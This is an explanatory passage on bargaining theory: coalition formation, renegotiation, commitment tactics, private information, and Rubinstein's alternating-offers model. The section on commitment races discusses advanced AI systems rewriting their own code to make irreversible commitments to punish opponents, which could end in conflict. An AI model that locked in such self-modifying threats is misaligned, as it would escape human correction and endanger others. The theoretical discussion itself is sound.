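Ray and Vohra also show that giving the proposer more power can make the result more efficient. Suppose a randomly chosen leader can pick any coalition, but must divide a fraction k of the coalition's output equally among all its members, including itself, and keeps the rest. In the running example, the leader gets 1 − 2k/3 from the full coalition and 0.8 − 0.4k from a pair, so it prefers the full coalition if k is less than 3/4. If k is 0, the leader takes everything, so it chooses the coalition that produces the most. This outcome is Pareto-optimal, but the other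 two agents get nothing.

Okada's results, including the per-head condition, assume that agents do not base their strategies on what happened in earlier rounds, such as who refused whom. Without this assumption, patient agents can often sustain any division that gives everyone at least their fallback, because they can punish anyone who departs from it.

In an experiment by Okada and Riedl, people formed pairs even when theory predicted they would not. One of three people made a single proposal, and all three got nothing if anyone in the proposed coalition refused. Self-interested responders should accept almost any offer, so the proposer should choose the full coalition and keep nearly all of the money. Yet when a pair could earn about 93 percent of what all three could earn together, people formed pairs in about 83 percent of 368 cases. Responders punished unequal offers by refusing them,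 so proposers had to offer substantial shares. As in Okada's model, satisfying one partner cost less than satisfying two, but here the reason was that responders resented low offers, not that they might get another round.

### What renegotiation changes

Once A and B have formed a pair, they could still gain by bringing in C, and Okada's main model lets them do so. A coalition's agreement remains binding while its members negotiate a larger coalition, and if those talks fail, they keep what they already have.

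Under these rules, n agents always reach an efficient coalition in at most n − 1 rounds. Suppose A proposes first and forms a pair with B, in which A gets 0.53 and B gets 0.27. In the next round, all three join and share the extra 0.2 equally, so A ends with 0.6, B with 0.33 and C with 0.07. C accepts 0.07 because it can no longer tempt A or B to abandon the other.

The full coalition therefore forms, but the first proposer gets nine times as much as the agent it initially left out. Renegotiation can also make the outcome less equal even when the full coalition would have formed without it. If a pair is worth only 0.5, the three agents would agree on equal shares at once without renegotiation. With renegotiation, A first forms a pair with B, and the final shares are 0.5 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.17 for C. B accepts a low share in the pair because it expects to gain more later, and A keeps the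 difference. Okada calls this a "first-mover rent."

### Free-riding on other agents' agreements

In many real cases, unlike those so far, agents outside a coalition benefit from it. If two countries agree to cut pollution, a third gets cleaner air without cutting its own. *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (Ray and Vohra, 1999) compares two cases in which an agent might prefer to stay out while the others cooperate. One is a cartel of three firms, with the same profits as in Marini's merger example. The other is a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they contribute to it.

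| | All three agree | One leaves, two stay | All act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cartel** | 12 each | 16 for the leaver, 8 each for the others | 9 each |
| **Public good** | 1 each | 2 for the leaver, 0.25 each for the others | 0 each |

In both cases, an agent would gain by leaving if the other two stayed together. In the cartel, the other two firms would split up, because each would earn 9 apart and only 8 together. The firm that left would then earn 9 instead of 16, so a firm that thinks ahead will stay in the cartel and earn 12.

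With the public good, if one agent leaves, the other two still do better together, getting 0.25 each instead of 0, so the agent that leaves can count on getting 2. At least one member of the full coalition must be getting less than 2, which makes the coalition hard to hold together. Nobody would leave if the other two could credibly threaten to split up, but they would each lose 0.25 by carrying out the threat.

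Ray and Vohra acknowledge that the two remaining agents could offer the third agent more to return, because the full coalition produces the most in total. But an agent might have to leave to get that better offer, and after it returned, another agent might try the same thing.

Their later survey shows how this can lead to a cycle. Suppose agreements last for one period. Each agent gets 12 if all three cooperate and 6 if all act alone. If one leaves, it gets 16 and the other two get 7 each. One of those two will then also leave, accepting 6 for a period so that all three can start again and get 12. The first leaver therefore gets 16 and then 6, instead of 12 twice. Leaving first is worse than staying if agents value a payoff in the next period at more than two thirds of the same payoff now.

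If the first leaver gets 19 instead of 16, an agent always does better by leaving, because the 7 it gains now is worth more than the 6 it loses a period later. The agents repeatedly form the full coalition and break it up, so they average about 9.67 each instead of 12.

### When a binding agreement is the obstacle

Binding agreements can prevent such cycles, since nobody can leave the full coalition without the others' consent. But they can also trap agents in a bad coalition. In an example that Ray and Vohra call the failed partnership, A and B are partners and get 5 each, while C gets 0. If A and B separated, all three would get 6. But B and C could then form a partnership that pays them 10 each and leaves A with nothing. So if A cares enough about the future, it refuses to release B, even though all three would prefer 6 each to the present arrangement.

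B and C could solve the problem by promising not to become partners, if A could enforce the promise. They could also pay A for its consent, since their partnership would earn enough to compensate A for the 5 it now gets.

Such payments can also create problems. Ray and Vohra describe an example from Armando Gomes and Philippe Jehiel in which all three agents do best by acting alone, so having no coalition is efficient. Any two can form a partnership that makes both of them somewhat worse off and the third much worse off. If large payments are possible, the efficient outcome does not last, because agents form these partnerships so that the outsider will pay them to split up.

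### The Nash bargaining solution and the core

The Nash bargaining solution extends to three or more agents by maximizing the product of all their gains over the disagreement point. In the running example, it gives each agent 1/3, but any two agents could get more by themselves. When the core is empty, every division has this defect. But Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of cooperation between agents too far apart to communicate, found that the Nash solution can lie outside the core even when the core is not empty.

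In Treutlein's example, each of A and B can produce 3 for itself, 2.5 each for A and B, or 2 for each of the three agents. C can produce 3 for itself or 0.5 each for A and B. Each agent's payoff is the sum of what all three produce for it.

If A, B and C all act selfishly, they get 3 each, which Treutlein takes as the disagreement point. The Nash solution gives A and B about 4.33 each and C about 5.67. But A and B can get 5 each by helping only each other. C gains a lot from joining them and has little to offer in return. A division of 5, 5 and 3 is in the core. The Nash solution is different because its formula compares a deal among all three only with the outcome if nobody cooperates, and leaves out what A and B could get as a pair.

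Treutlein also proved that the core is never empty if payoffs are additively separable, which means that each agent's payoff is a sum of contributions, one from each agent, and no agent's contribution depends on what the others do. The running example does not meet this condition because a second agent adds 0.8 to what the first can produce, but a third adds only 0.2.

The theorem also depends on how outsiders respond when a group breaks away. Treutlein assumes that the group expects the worst response short of outright threats. The outsiders may form any coalitions and choose any compromise that is Pareto-optimal for their members, even if it is bad for the group that left. If each outsider instead acts alone and selfishly, the core can be empty even when payoffs are additively separable.

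Treutlein gives an example in which A and B get 5 each and C gets 15 if they all act selfishly, because C benefits from what A and B do for themselves. If A and B cooperate with each other, they get 8 each and C gets 5. C will reject any deal that gives it less than 15, since it expects to get that much if the others act selfishly. But any deal that gives C 15 leaves A and B able to do better as a pair.

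C's 15 depends on A and B not cooperating, so it is a questionable fallback. Treutlein suggests defining an agent's fallback as the most it could get if the others chose the compromise that was worst for it. C's fallback would then be 5. Settling for 10 would be capitulating if C's fallback is 15, but only yielding if it is 5.

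## Reasons to hold out: commitments and private limits

In most of the games so far, agents took no steps to stop themselves from yielding, and they all knew what a deal was worth to the others. Real bargaining often differs on both points. A union leader promises the members a certain wage, so that accepting less would put the leader's job at risk. A house buyer hides the most she would pay. Each may be acting sensibly, yet both tactics can prevent deals that everyone would have preferred to no agreement.

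### Making a refusal credible

The house buyer's vow to pay no more than $16,000 was an empty threat, since the house is worth $20,000 to him. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explains that the buyer could make the threat real by betting a third person $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001 including the lost bet. That is more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse it. The seller, who would accept as little as $15,000, does best to sell for $16,000, so the buyer gains by making some of his own options worse.

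The same tactic works in the insist-or-yield game. If A visibly binds itself to insist before B chooses, B gets 1 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so B yields. A then gets 3, twice the 1.5 it averages in the equilibrium where each player insists half the time.

Bargainers can also bind themselves in ways less artificial than a bet. Union officials who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 can persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less than $2. A government can send negotiators when a law fixes their terms and the legislature will not meet in time to change it. A union that deals with many employers can point out that a concession to one would weaken its position with the others.

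These methods work only if the other side can see the commitment and cannot undo it. The seller of the house, for example, could pay the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling's remedy is for the buyer to bet with many people, because bringing them all into the negotiation would be expensive for the seller.

Schelling then imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to make an offer with those words wins, since the other can only take it or leave it. But if the two bargain by letter, both may swear to an offer before either letter arrives. If the buyer has sworn to pay at most $16,000 and the seller to accept at least $19,000, they cannot trade, although both would have gained from any price between $15,000 and $20,000. A person whom letters cannot reach has an advantage, because they will never learn of an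 oath that might deter them from swearing their own.

Few real commitments are so absolute, and when two commitments clash, both sides have reason to look for a way out. Schelling notes that a bargainer who wants to retreat may need an excuse, so the opponent can gain by supplying one, for example by arguing that a smaller raise is still consistent with the principle the union has sworn to defend. But a commitment with an available excuse is weaker from the start, because the other side has less reason to yield.

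### When backing down may be costly

Vincent Crawford built a formal model of this risk in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each learns its own cost of backing down but not the other's, then decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer.

Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, uses a simple version with a pie of size 1. With probability q, a bargainer would lose more than the whole pie by backing down, and so is stuck. Otherwise, the bargainer loses nothing by backing down and is free to do so. If both back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what remains.

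Suppose q is 0.2 and bargainers A and B both plan to ask for half, but A considers asking for 0.65 instead. If A turns out to be stuck and B is free, A gets 0.65. If A is free, it can back down and still get at least 0.5. A loses by asking for more only if both are stuck, which happens 4 percent of the time. Asking for 0.65 therefore raises A's average payoff from 0.5 to about 0.55. B cannot discourage this by standing firm whenever it is free, because it would average 0.40 by standing firm and 0.41 by backing down.

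If the two start from compatible demands, one of them gets half or less and has a similar reason to ask for more. Dutta proves that every equilibrium therefore carries some risk of disagreement if q is below 1/2. For any q between 0 and 1, there is also an equilibrium in which the two fail to agree with probability q². If q is 0.5, for example, both can demand 3/4 and back down whenever they are free to, so they fail to agree a quarter of the time.

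### Attempts that succeed only sometimes

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a stronger conclusion in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). In their main case, each side effectively chooses only whether to try to commit to taking the whole pie. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the other. If only one side is committed, the other gives way and gets nothing. If neither is committed, they share equally. If both are, there is no deal.

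Suppose B makes an attempt. If A makes one too, A gets the whole pie when only its own attempt succeeds, which has probability q(1 − q), and half the pie when both attempts fail, which has probability (1 − q)², so its average payoff is (1 − q²)/2. If A makes no attempt, it gets half the pie when B's attempt fails and nothing otherwise. The table shows A's average payoff in all four cases.

| | B attempts | B does not attempt |
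|---|---|---|
| **A attempts** | (1 − q²)/2 | (1 + q)/2 |
| **A does not attempt** | (1 − q)/2 | 1/2 |

For any q between 0 and 1, A does better in the top row whatever B does, so attempting is a dominant strategy for A, and likewise for B. Both therefore make the attempt, and talks fail with probability q². As in the prisoner's dilemma, both sides end up worse off than if neither had tried. If q is 0.5, talks fail a quarter of the time and each side expects 0.375 instead of 0.5.

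A small cost of attempting does not deter either bargainer. When B attempts, A gains q(1 − q)/2 by attempting too, before subtracting the cost. This gain is 0.125 if q is 0.5, so at that value both still attempt unless an attempt costs at least an eighth of the pie.

If commitments never fail (q = 1), however, and B is going to commit, A gets nothing whether it commits or not, so even a tiny cost of committing makes A give way. There are then two equilibria in which the sides reach a deal and one takes everything, and a third in which conflict is likely. If commitments can fail, the equilibria with a guaranteed deal disappear, because A always has some chance of being the only side committed if it tries. Yet the losses are greatest when failure is rare. At q = 0.9, talks break down 81 percent of the time and each side expects less than a tenth of the pie.

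### Whether extreme demands make refusal more likely

Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that an attempt to commit to a demand has the same chance of success whether a bargainer claims the whole pie or a little more than half. Dutta objects that this chance should depend on how people respond to the demand. A bargainer who is offered almost nothing has little to gain by conceding, so an extreme demand makes the other side more likely to stand firm.

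To test the objection, Dutta lets the cost of backing down take any value within a range. Both sides learn the two costs almost exactly before they decide whether to concede. This is realistic for some public disputes. When the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill, neither knew at first whom the public would support. Polls and rallies soon showed that Hazare had more to lose by retreating, and the government backed down. In this version of the model, no equilibrium includes disagreement if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be at least as high as under a uniform distribution.

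A later model, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), adds further rounds of talks. Two bargainers announce demands in each round. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each bargainer can stick or concede, and the penalty for conceding grows the further a bargainer has to retreat. If both stick, they make new demands in the next round.

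Suppose a bargainer loses one further unit for each unit conceded, a payoff one round later is worth 0.9 as much, and the two expect to settle on 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. B can instead ask for 0.13. If A concedes, it gets 0.87 minus a further loss of 0.03, or 0.84. That is more than the 0.81 that A would get by waiting a round for 0.9. B, however, would get only 0.07 by conceding and 0.09 by waiting, so B can be expected to stand firm and A to give in. The lopsided deal fails because B's share is so small that B would lose more by conceding than by waiting.

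If both sides are equally patient and each faces a penalty of one unit for every unit it concedes, the only divisions that survive give each side between 1/3 and 2/3. If the penalty is nine units, the range narrows to between about 0.47 and 0.53. A bargainer who faces a higher penalty than the other does better, as Schelling argued. When both penalties are very large, a side whose penalty is twice the other's gets a share twice as large.

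Dutta proves that bargainers agree at once if they are "familiar", meaning that they never settle into a course of action when both would prefer another one that they expect to follow in some other round. Unfamiliar bargainers may start with incompatible demands and soften them over several rounds, but there is a limit to how long they can delay. If nobody can concede within a round, even familiar bargainers may never agree.

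The model also assumes that a bargainer is penalized for conceding within a round but not for making a smaller demand in the next one. Dutta defends this assumption by citing the talks between Canada and the United States over Arctic waters in the 1980s. Canada had publicly claimed sovereignty, which left it little room to compromise, but the negotiators later avoided the issue and Canada could retreat from its earlier demand. The assumption is less plausible when the public remembers the original promise.

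Commitments that rarely bind may do little to prevent agreement. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* gives the example of the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras, who declared in May 2015 that his government would not back down on pensions and labour. In July he accepted pension cuts as part of an 86 billion euro rescue package. In Tatur's model, two sides first announce slightly incompatible prices. If both are free to compromise, they settle between those prices, so the announcements determine where the compromise lies even when neither side is bound. As the chance of being committed shrinks towards zero, the two sides almost always agree. If they are also equally able to commit and to haggle, the price approaches the Nash bargaining solution.

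The laboratory evidence comes mostly from commitments that cannot fail. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs divide 12 euros. One person proposed a division, and if the other refused, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In some sessions, the responder could first commit to refusing anything below a chosen amount. Self-interested responders would maximize their earnings by committing to 10 euros, which left the proposer the same 2 euros as a refusal, but most asked for about half. When both people could commit at the same time, they again chose about half, perhaps because an equal split was the obvious division to coordinate on.

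In the later rounds, almost all pairs with the option to commit reached a deal, while pairs without it kept losing money through refusals. Commitment can therefore make agreement easier when people use it to announce a moderate demand. But Chlaß and Miettinen attribute the moderation partly to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity, so their results do not show what purely self-interested agents would do. The results also do not test the 2008 argument, which depends on attempts to commit that sometimes fail.

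Commitments that expire can also lead self-interested agents to a quick deal. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) studies agents who take turns making offers and can commit for one round at a time, at a small cost. The proposer has no reason to commit, because it can see the responder's commitment, offer just enough to meet it, and keep the rest. The responder therefore commits to the largest share that the proposer would give up rather than wait. They agree at once, but the advantage passes from the proposer to the responder.

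### Unanimity and majority rule

In a larger group, the effect of commitments depends on whether a deal needs everyone's consent. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, compare voting rules in a model where members divide a pie. At the start of each round, every member can announce the smallest share they will accept, and each announcement becomes binding with the same probability. One member is then chosen at random to make a proposal, and that member's own commitment lapses. If too few members accept the proposal, the group starts another round.

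Suppose three members must all agree, each commitment binds half the time, and a payoff one round later is worth 0.9 as much. In one equilibrium, everyone announces a minimum share of about 0.42, and waiting for another round is worth about 0.29 to each member. If only one responder's commitment binds, the proposer can give that responder 0.42 and the other 0.29, and keep 0.29. If both bind, the proposer would keep only 0.16 and so prefers to wait. A quarter of rounds therefore end without agreement.

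Neither responder can profitably prevent this by asking for less. To make a deal possible when both commitments bind, a responder would have to lower its minimum to 0.29, which it could get without any commitment.

Under unanimity, a wasteful equilibrium like this always exists. The three members can also agree at once if each announces a moderate minimum of 0.35, but this is an equilibrium only if commitments bind at least half the time. When they bind less often, a member does better by raising its minimum to 0.40 and hoping the other responder's commitment fails.

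The wasteful equilibrium gets much worse as membership grows. Suppose ten members must agree unanimously and each commitment binds half the time. They can then be in an equilibrium where a round succeeds only if at least eight of the nine responders' commitments fail, which happens about 2 percent of the time.

The problem disappears when agreement doesn't require every member's vote. If two votes out of three are enough, the proposer needs only one responder and picks whoever demands less. A responder with a high minimum risks being left out, so the responders undercut each other until neither demands more than waiting is worth to them. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that agreement is immediate under any rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all members but one.

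This result assumes that members' strategies do not depend on earlier rounds and that the size of the pie does not depend on who votes for the division. Excluding someone therefore does not reduce the total, unlike in the coalitions where a third agent adds to the output. The excluded member still gets nothing, and Miettinen and Vanberg set aside the harm that a majority could do to those it outvotes. Groups such as the European Union require unanimity for some decisions partly to prevent such harm.

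### Commitment races

If the first agent to commit wins, every agent has a reason to commit quickly. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this can lead agents to commit before they have thought enough about the consequences. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options arose. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to give in, and gives in to credible threats unless it is worried about its reputation.

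Learning something can harm an agent like this. In the insist-or-yield game, suppose B is about to find out whether A has bound itself to insist. If A has, B will yield and get 1. B may prefer to bind itself before it finds out, so that A has to adapt instead. But A can reason the same way, and if both bind themselves before finding out what the other has done, both get nothing. The outcome depends on which agent commits before learning about the other's commitment, not on which acts earlier by the clock.

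Kokotajlo worries mainly about advanced AI systems that could alter their own code to make commitments permanent. Suppose two such systems commit to punishing anyone who makes unfair demands, but one defines a fair deal by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Each would see itself as only resisting unfair demands, yet the two could end up at war. Even a small difference between the two solutions can prevent a deal. In the earlier tariff example, if the European Union has bound itself to refuse anything above the Nash solution of 1/3, and the candidate country to refuse anything below the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution of about 0.38, they cannot agree on any tariff.

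One objection is that people rarely get into damaging fights over threats, so there is little reason to expect other agents to. Kokotajlo tentatively replies that people find it hard to bind themselves completely and usually have reputations to protect, while software might be able to commit more firmly and have less to fear from retaliation. This reply shows that the danger could be greater for software, but not how likely it is.

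A second objection is that there is no need to hurry. According to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post, an agent can take as long as it likes to choose a good commitment if it doesn't examine the other agent until it has finished. The post also recommends commitments that punish excessive demands only in part. If two agents each claim 51 percent of a pie, the proposed rule leaves each with 47 percent, so a slight misjudgement costs them together 6 percent of the pie instead of all of it.

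The post's author later found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that had bound itself without knowing about the exception. The agent gets more by yielding to such an opponent than by fighting it, and the exception cannot have encouraged the opponent to commit. But if many agents reason this way, those that commit blindly to large demands will do well, and agents will again race to commit.

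A reader of the post replied that refusing is meant to deter the opponent's earlier decision to become immovable. Suppose an agent thinks an equal split of $10 is fair and meets an opponent bound to demand $6. If the agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the opponent gets less than $5 on average. An opponent that foresees this has no reason to bind itself to demanding more than $5. The defence fails against opponents that did not foresee it, and every refusal leaves both sides without a deal. The defence also requires some agreement about what is fair, which was missing in the tariff example. Commitments that depend on the content of the other side's commitment may avoid some of these losses, as discussed later.

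### Private limits

Bargainers who cannot bind themselves may still hold out if neither knows how far the other would go. A buyer with a high limit wants to seem to have a low one, and a seller wants to exaggerate how much keeping the object is worth. If both do this, they may miss a deal within both their limits.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each trader privately knows what the object is worth to them and cares only about their own average gain in money. The two values are independent, and each can lie anywhere in a known range. The ranges overlap, so either trader may value the object more.

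Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium that meets all of the following requirements:

1. The two trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
2. Neither expects to lose by taking part, whatever their own value is.
3. No outsider pays a subsidy.

The theorem covers any number of rounds and any kind of mediator, because every equilibrium of every procedure has an equivalent procedure in which both parties honestly report their values to a mediator, who then applies the strategies they would have used.

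The impossibility is easiest to explain when both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If trade is always efficient, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer can always pretend to have a slightly lower value, so honesty is worthwhile only if the buyer's expected gain rises with v at a rate equal to the probability of trade. This gain must be at least 0 when v is 0, so it must be at least v²/2 for a buyer with value v, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.

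The same reasoning applies to the seller, who must also expect 1/6 on average. Together the buyer and seller need 1/3, but the gains from efficient trade average only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6. Without that subsidy, getting both parties to reveal their values means giving up some worthwhile trades.

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a procedure in which a buyer and a seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise, they don't trade.

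With the same uniform values, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. A higher bid makes a trade more likely but also raises the price of trades that would have happened anyway. For a buyer with value 0.6, these effects balance at a bid of about 0.48, which is below the buyer's full value. A seller with value 0.4 asks for about 0.52, so the two don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have made both better off.

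In general, the bid reaches the asking price only if

2v/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2c/3 + 1/4, or v − c ≥ 1/4.

So the buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The buyer's value is higher half the time, but by 1/4 or more only 9/32 of the time. They therefore complete 9/16 of the worthwhile deals and lose 7/16, or about 44 percent.

The lost deals are the least valuable ones. Average gains with this procedure are 9/64, about 84 percent of the 1/6 that the parties would gain if every worthwhile deal took place. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised procedure can do better on average when values are uniform. But the parties can do worse. If every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks for 1, they essentially never trade, and nobody can gain by changing only their own price.

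These losses depend on uncertainty about whether a worthwhile deal exists at all. If the seller's value is always below 1 and the buyer's is always above it, a fixed price of 1 leads to trade every time. The two people in the insist-or-yield game both know that either deal is better than none, so the theorem does not explain why they would fail to agree. It does apply to a house sale in which the buyer cannot tell whether the seller's "lowest price" is a bluff or a real limit, and a seller who never bluffed would give up much of the gain.

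### Evidence from used-car auctions

The theory is hard to test because researchers cannot directly observe what an object is worth to each side. Bradley Larsen estimated these values in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (2021), using records of about 270,000 cars offered at wholesale auctions in the United States. Sellers there set a secret reserve price. If the highest bid falls short of it, the auction house carries offers between the seller and the highest bidder until they agree or one gives up.

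Larsen used the bids, reserve prices and responses to offers to set limits on what each side could have been willing to accept, and estimated that in more than half of the failed negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The failures lost between 12 and 23 percent of the available gains from trade. The 16 percent loss in the uniform example falls within that range, but partly by coincidence, since car values are not uniformly distributed and the auction reveals something about the buyer before bargaining starts. The estimates also cannot separate losses caused by private information from those caused by a poor choice of equilibrium or a dealer's wish to seem tough in future sales. But they show that experienced traders with money at stake regularly walk away from deals that would have benefited them both.

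## The cost of delay as a reason to yield

Bargainers usually lose something while they hold out. During a strike, workers go without wages and the employer without output. A bargainer who would lose more by waiting than by accepting the current offer has a selfish reason to accept it. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), Ariel Rubinstein showed that under certain conditions this reason alone determines whether two people agree and on what terms.

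### Alternating offers

A and B take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1, and A goes first. If B accepts, the game ends. If B refuses, B makes a proposal one round later, and they keep alternating until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. A payoff one round later is worth only a fraction δ, the discount factor, of the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, each round of waiting reduces the value of a payoff by a tenth.

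The reasoning is easiest to follow with a fixed number of rounds, a version that Ingolf Ståhl studied in the 1970s. With one round, A can demand everything, because B gets nothing by refusing. With two rounds, B could refuse and then take everything, which is worth 0.9 now, so A has to offer 0.9 and keeps 0.1. With three rounds, refusing would make B the first proposer in a two-round game, where B would keep 0.1. That is worth 0.09 now, so A offers 0.09 and keeps 0.91. As more rounds are added, A's share alternately falls and rises, but by less each time. A gets about 0.18 with four rounds, 0.84 with five, 0.34 with ten and 0.52 with 50.

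The game has no last round from which to work backwards. But as Ray (2006) observes in *Binding Agreements I*, it looks like a repeated game. After two refusals, A is in the same position as at the start. Let M be the most a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the least.

1. By refusing, the responder becomes the proposer a round later, which is worth at most δM now. The responder therefore accepts any offer above δM, so the proposer gets at least 1 − δM. This means m ≥ 1 − δM.
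2. Refusing is also worth at least δm to the responder, who won't accept less than that. So the proposer gets at most 1 − δm, and M ≤ 1 − δm.
3. Putting the second inequality into the first gives m ≥ 1 − δ + δ²m, or m ≥ 1/(1 + δ). Putting the first into the second gives M ≤ 1/(1 + δ).

Since M cannot be smaller than m, both equal 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, A asks for 0.526 and B accepts 0.474 at once. B could get 0.526 by refusing and making the next proposal, but that share a round later is worth 0.9 × 0.526, or 0.474, now. So B yields because waiting would cancel the gain from a larger share, although neither side actually waits.

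The first proposer's advantage shrinks as both bargainers become more patient. If both have a discount factor (δ) of 0.99, the first proposer, A, gets a share of 0.503. If their discount factors differ, A's share is (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_Aδ_B). A gets 0.69 when δ_A is 0.95 and δ_B is 0.9, but only 0.34 when the values are swapped, despite proposing first.

### What the result depends on

Rubinstein's result depends on the rule against empty threats. Suppose A always demands 0.9 and refuses anything less, and B always gives way. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and a similar pair supports any other division. But if B offered 0.85, A would do better to accept, because refusing would bring at most 0.9 a round later, which is worth only 0.81 now. A's threat to refuse is therefore empty, and subgame perfection rules it out.

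Waiting must also be costly, and the form of the cost matters. Suppose each side loses a fixed amount for every round of delay, 0.01 of the pie for A and 0.02 for B. Then A, as first proposer, gets the whole pie. If the costs are reversed, A gets 0.01 and B gets 0.99. A fixed cost does not shrink with a bargainer's share, so the side with the lower cost can keep demanding more until the other has nothing left to give up. Few people would expect such a small difference to settle a real negotiation so completely.

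The exact rules about taking turns matter even when offers follow each other very quickly. Suppose A and B are equally impatient, but after refusing an offer, A needs two minutes to make a counter-offer and B needs only one. A then gets about a third of the pie, because A loses twice as much time with each refusal. A would get the same share if the delays were two seconds and one second. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, object that a marginal feature determines the whole outcome. If the two make offers simultaneously, patient bargainers may waste time refusing, as in Dekel's example, and if they must pay to attend each round, they may never agree.

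Rubinstein also assumes that nothing happens between offers except the passage of time. But a union without a contract can strike or keep working on the old terms. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the parties play a game like this in every round without a deal, and found that there can then be many subgame-perfect equilibria. The parties can use their behaviour during the dispute to reward or punish each other, so how much each loses by waiting is no longer fixed.

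Finally, each side must know how much the other loses from delay. If a seller doesn't know how much a buyer stands to gain, the buyer can use delay to show that the gain is small. In a 1986 model by Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry, buyers with the most to gain accept the seller's first offer. Those with somewhat less to gain make a counter-offer that the seller will accept. Those with the least to gain signal this by making a counter-offer they know the seller will refuse, because only a buyer who loses little from delay would waste a round.

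### Waiting for the other side to yield

Unlike Rubinstein's bargainers, who can propose any division, the agents in the insist-or-yield game have only two possible deals, one preferred by each agent. If both insist, they reach a deal only when one yields. Suppose they can keep insisting for as long as they like. The one who yields gets 1 and the other gets 3, but both payoffs lose value at a rate of 0.1 per period while they wait. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

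In one equilibrium, A never yields and B yields immediately. In another, the roles are reversed. If nothing distinguishes the agents, the natural equilibrium to consider is the one in which both behave alike. There, each must be indifferent between yielding now and waiting a little longer. Otherwise, both would yield immediately or both would wait, and neither can be an equilibrium.

Suppose B yields at rate λ, so that in a short time t, the chance that B yields is λt. By waiting for that time, A has a chance of λt of getting 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2λt on average. But A also delays the payoff of 1 that it could have had by yielding, which costs 0.1 × 1 × t. The gain and the cost are equal when

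λ = (0.1 × 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.05.

In general, the rate of yielding is the discount rate times the yielder's payoff, divided by the extra payoff from winning.

Each agent yields at a rate of 0.05 per period, so the contest ends at a rate of 0.1 per period and lasts ten periods on average. Both agents are still insisting after ten periods in about 37 percent of cases, and after 30 periods in 5 percent. Yielding at the start is one of an agent's best choices, so each agent's average payoff is the 1 that it would get by doing so. Together they get 2, half of the 4 that an immediate deal would have been worth, and lose the rest by waiting.

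The agents do worse here than in the version with a single choice, where each averaged 1.5 even though a quarter of encounters ended with no deal. They almost always reach a deal eventually, but because they can hold out for longer, the delay cancels everything they could hope to gain by winning.

Raising the discount rate doesn't reduce the agents' loss from delay. If the rate doubles to 0.2, both agents yield twice as fast and the average wait falls to five periods, but the payoffs lose value twice as fast, so the agents still lose half the total. The loss depends only on the gap between the two payoffs. If the winner got 2.2 and the yielder 1.8, the agents would lose only a tenth of the total.

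In this equilibrium, the more patient agent yields faster, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Suppose A's discount rate is 0.1 and B's is 0.2. B loses twice as much as A by waiting, so A has to yield twice as fast to keep B indifferent between waiting and yielding. B's rate of yielding depends only on A's impatience, so B's higher discount rate does not change it.

### Pretending to be obstinate

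Abreu and Gul resolve this oddity by making each side slightly unsure what kind of agent it faces. In their model, each bargainer has some chance of being obstinate, meaning that it always makes the same demand and accepts nothing less. All other bargainers are rational. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Levin (2006) contrasts this model with earlier models of private information, in which the order and timing of offers were critical.

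A rational bargainer has a reason to imitate an obstinate one, because the other side will eventually yield to someone who seems certain never to yield. Revealing that it is rational puts a bargainer at a great disadvantage. Suppose B has shown that it is willing to compromise, while A might still be obstinate. B will not wait forever for A to yield. Just before B would yield, a rational A would rather hold on a little longer than settle, so B gains nothing by waiting through those last moments and might as well yield sooner. The same argument applies to that earlier time, and to each one before it, so B might as well yield at the start. Abreu and Gul credit Roger Myerson with this argument for the case where only one side may be obstinate.

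If both sides may be obstinate, a bargainer who makes an offer between the two demands reveals that it is rational, which amounts to conceding everything. Each side therefore either sticks to its opening demand or accepts the other's in full. When the two can make offers frequently, this holds whatever the rules about whose turn it is. The result is again a war of attrition, but with only one equilibrium.

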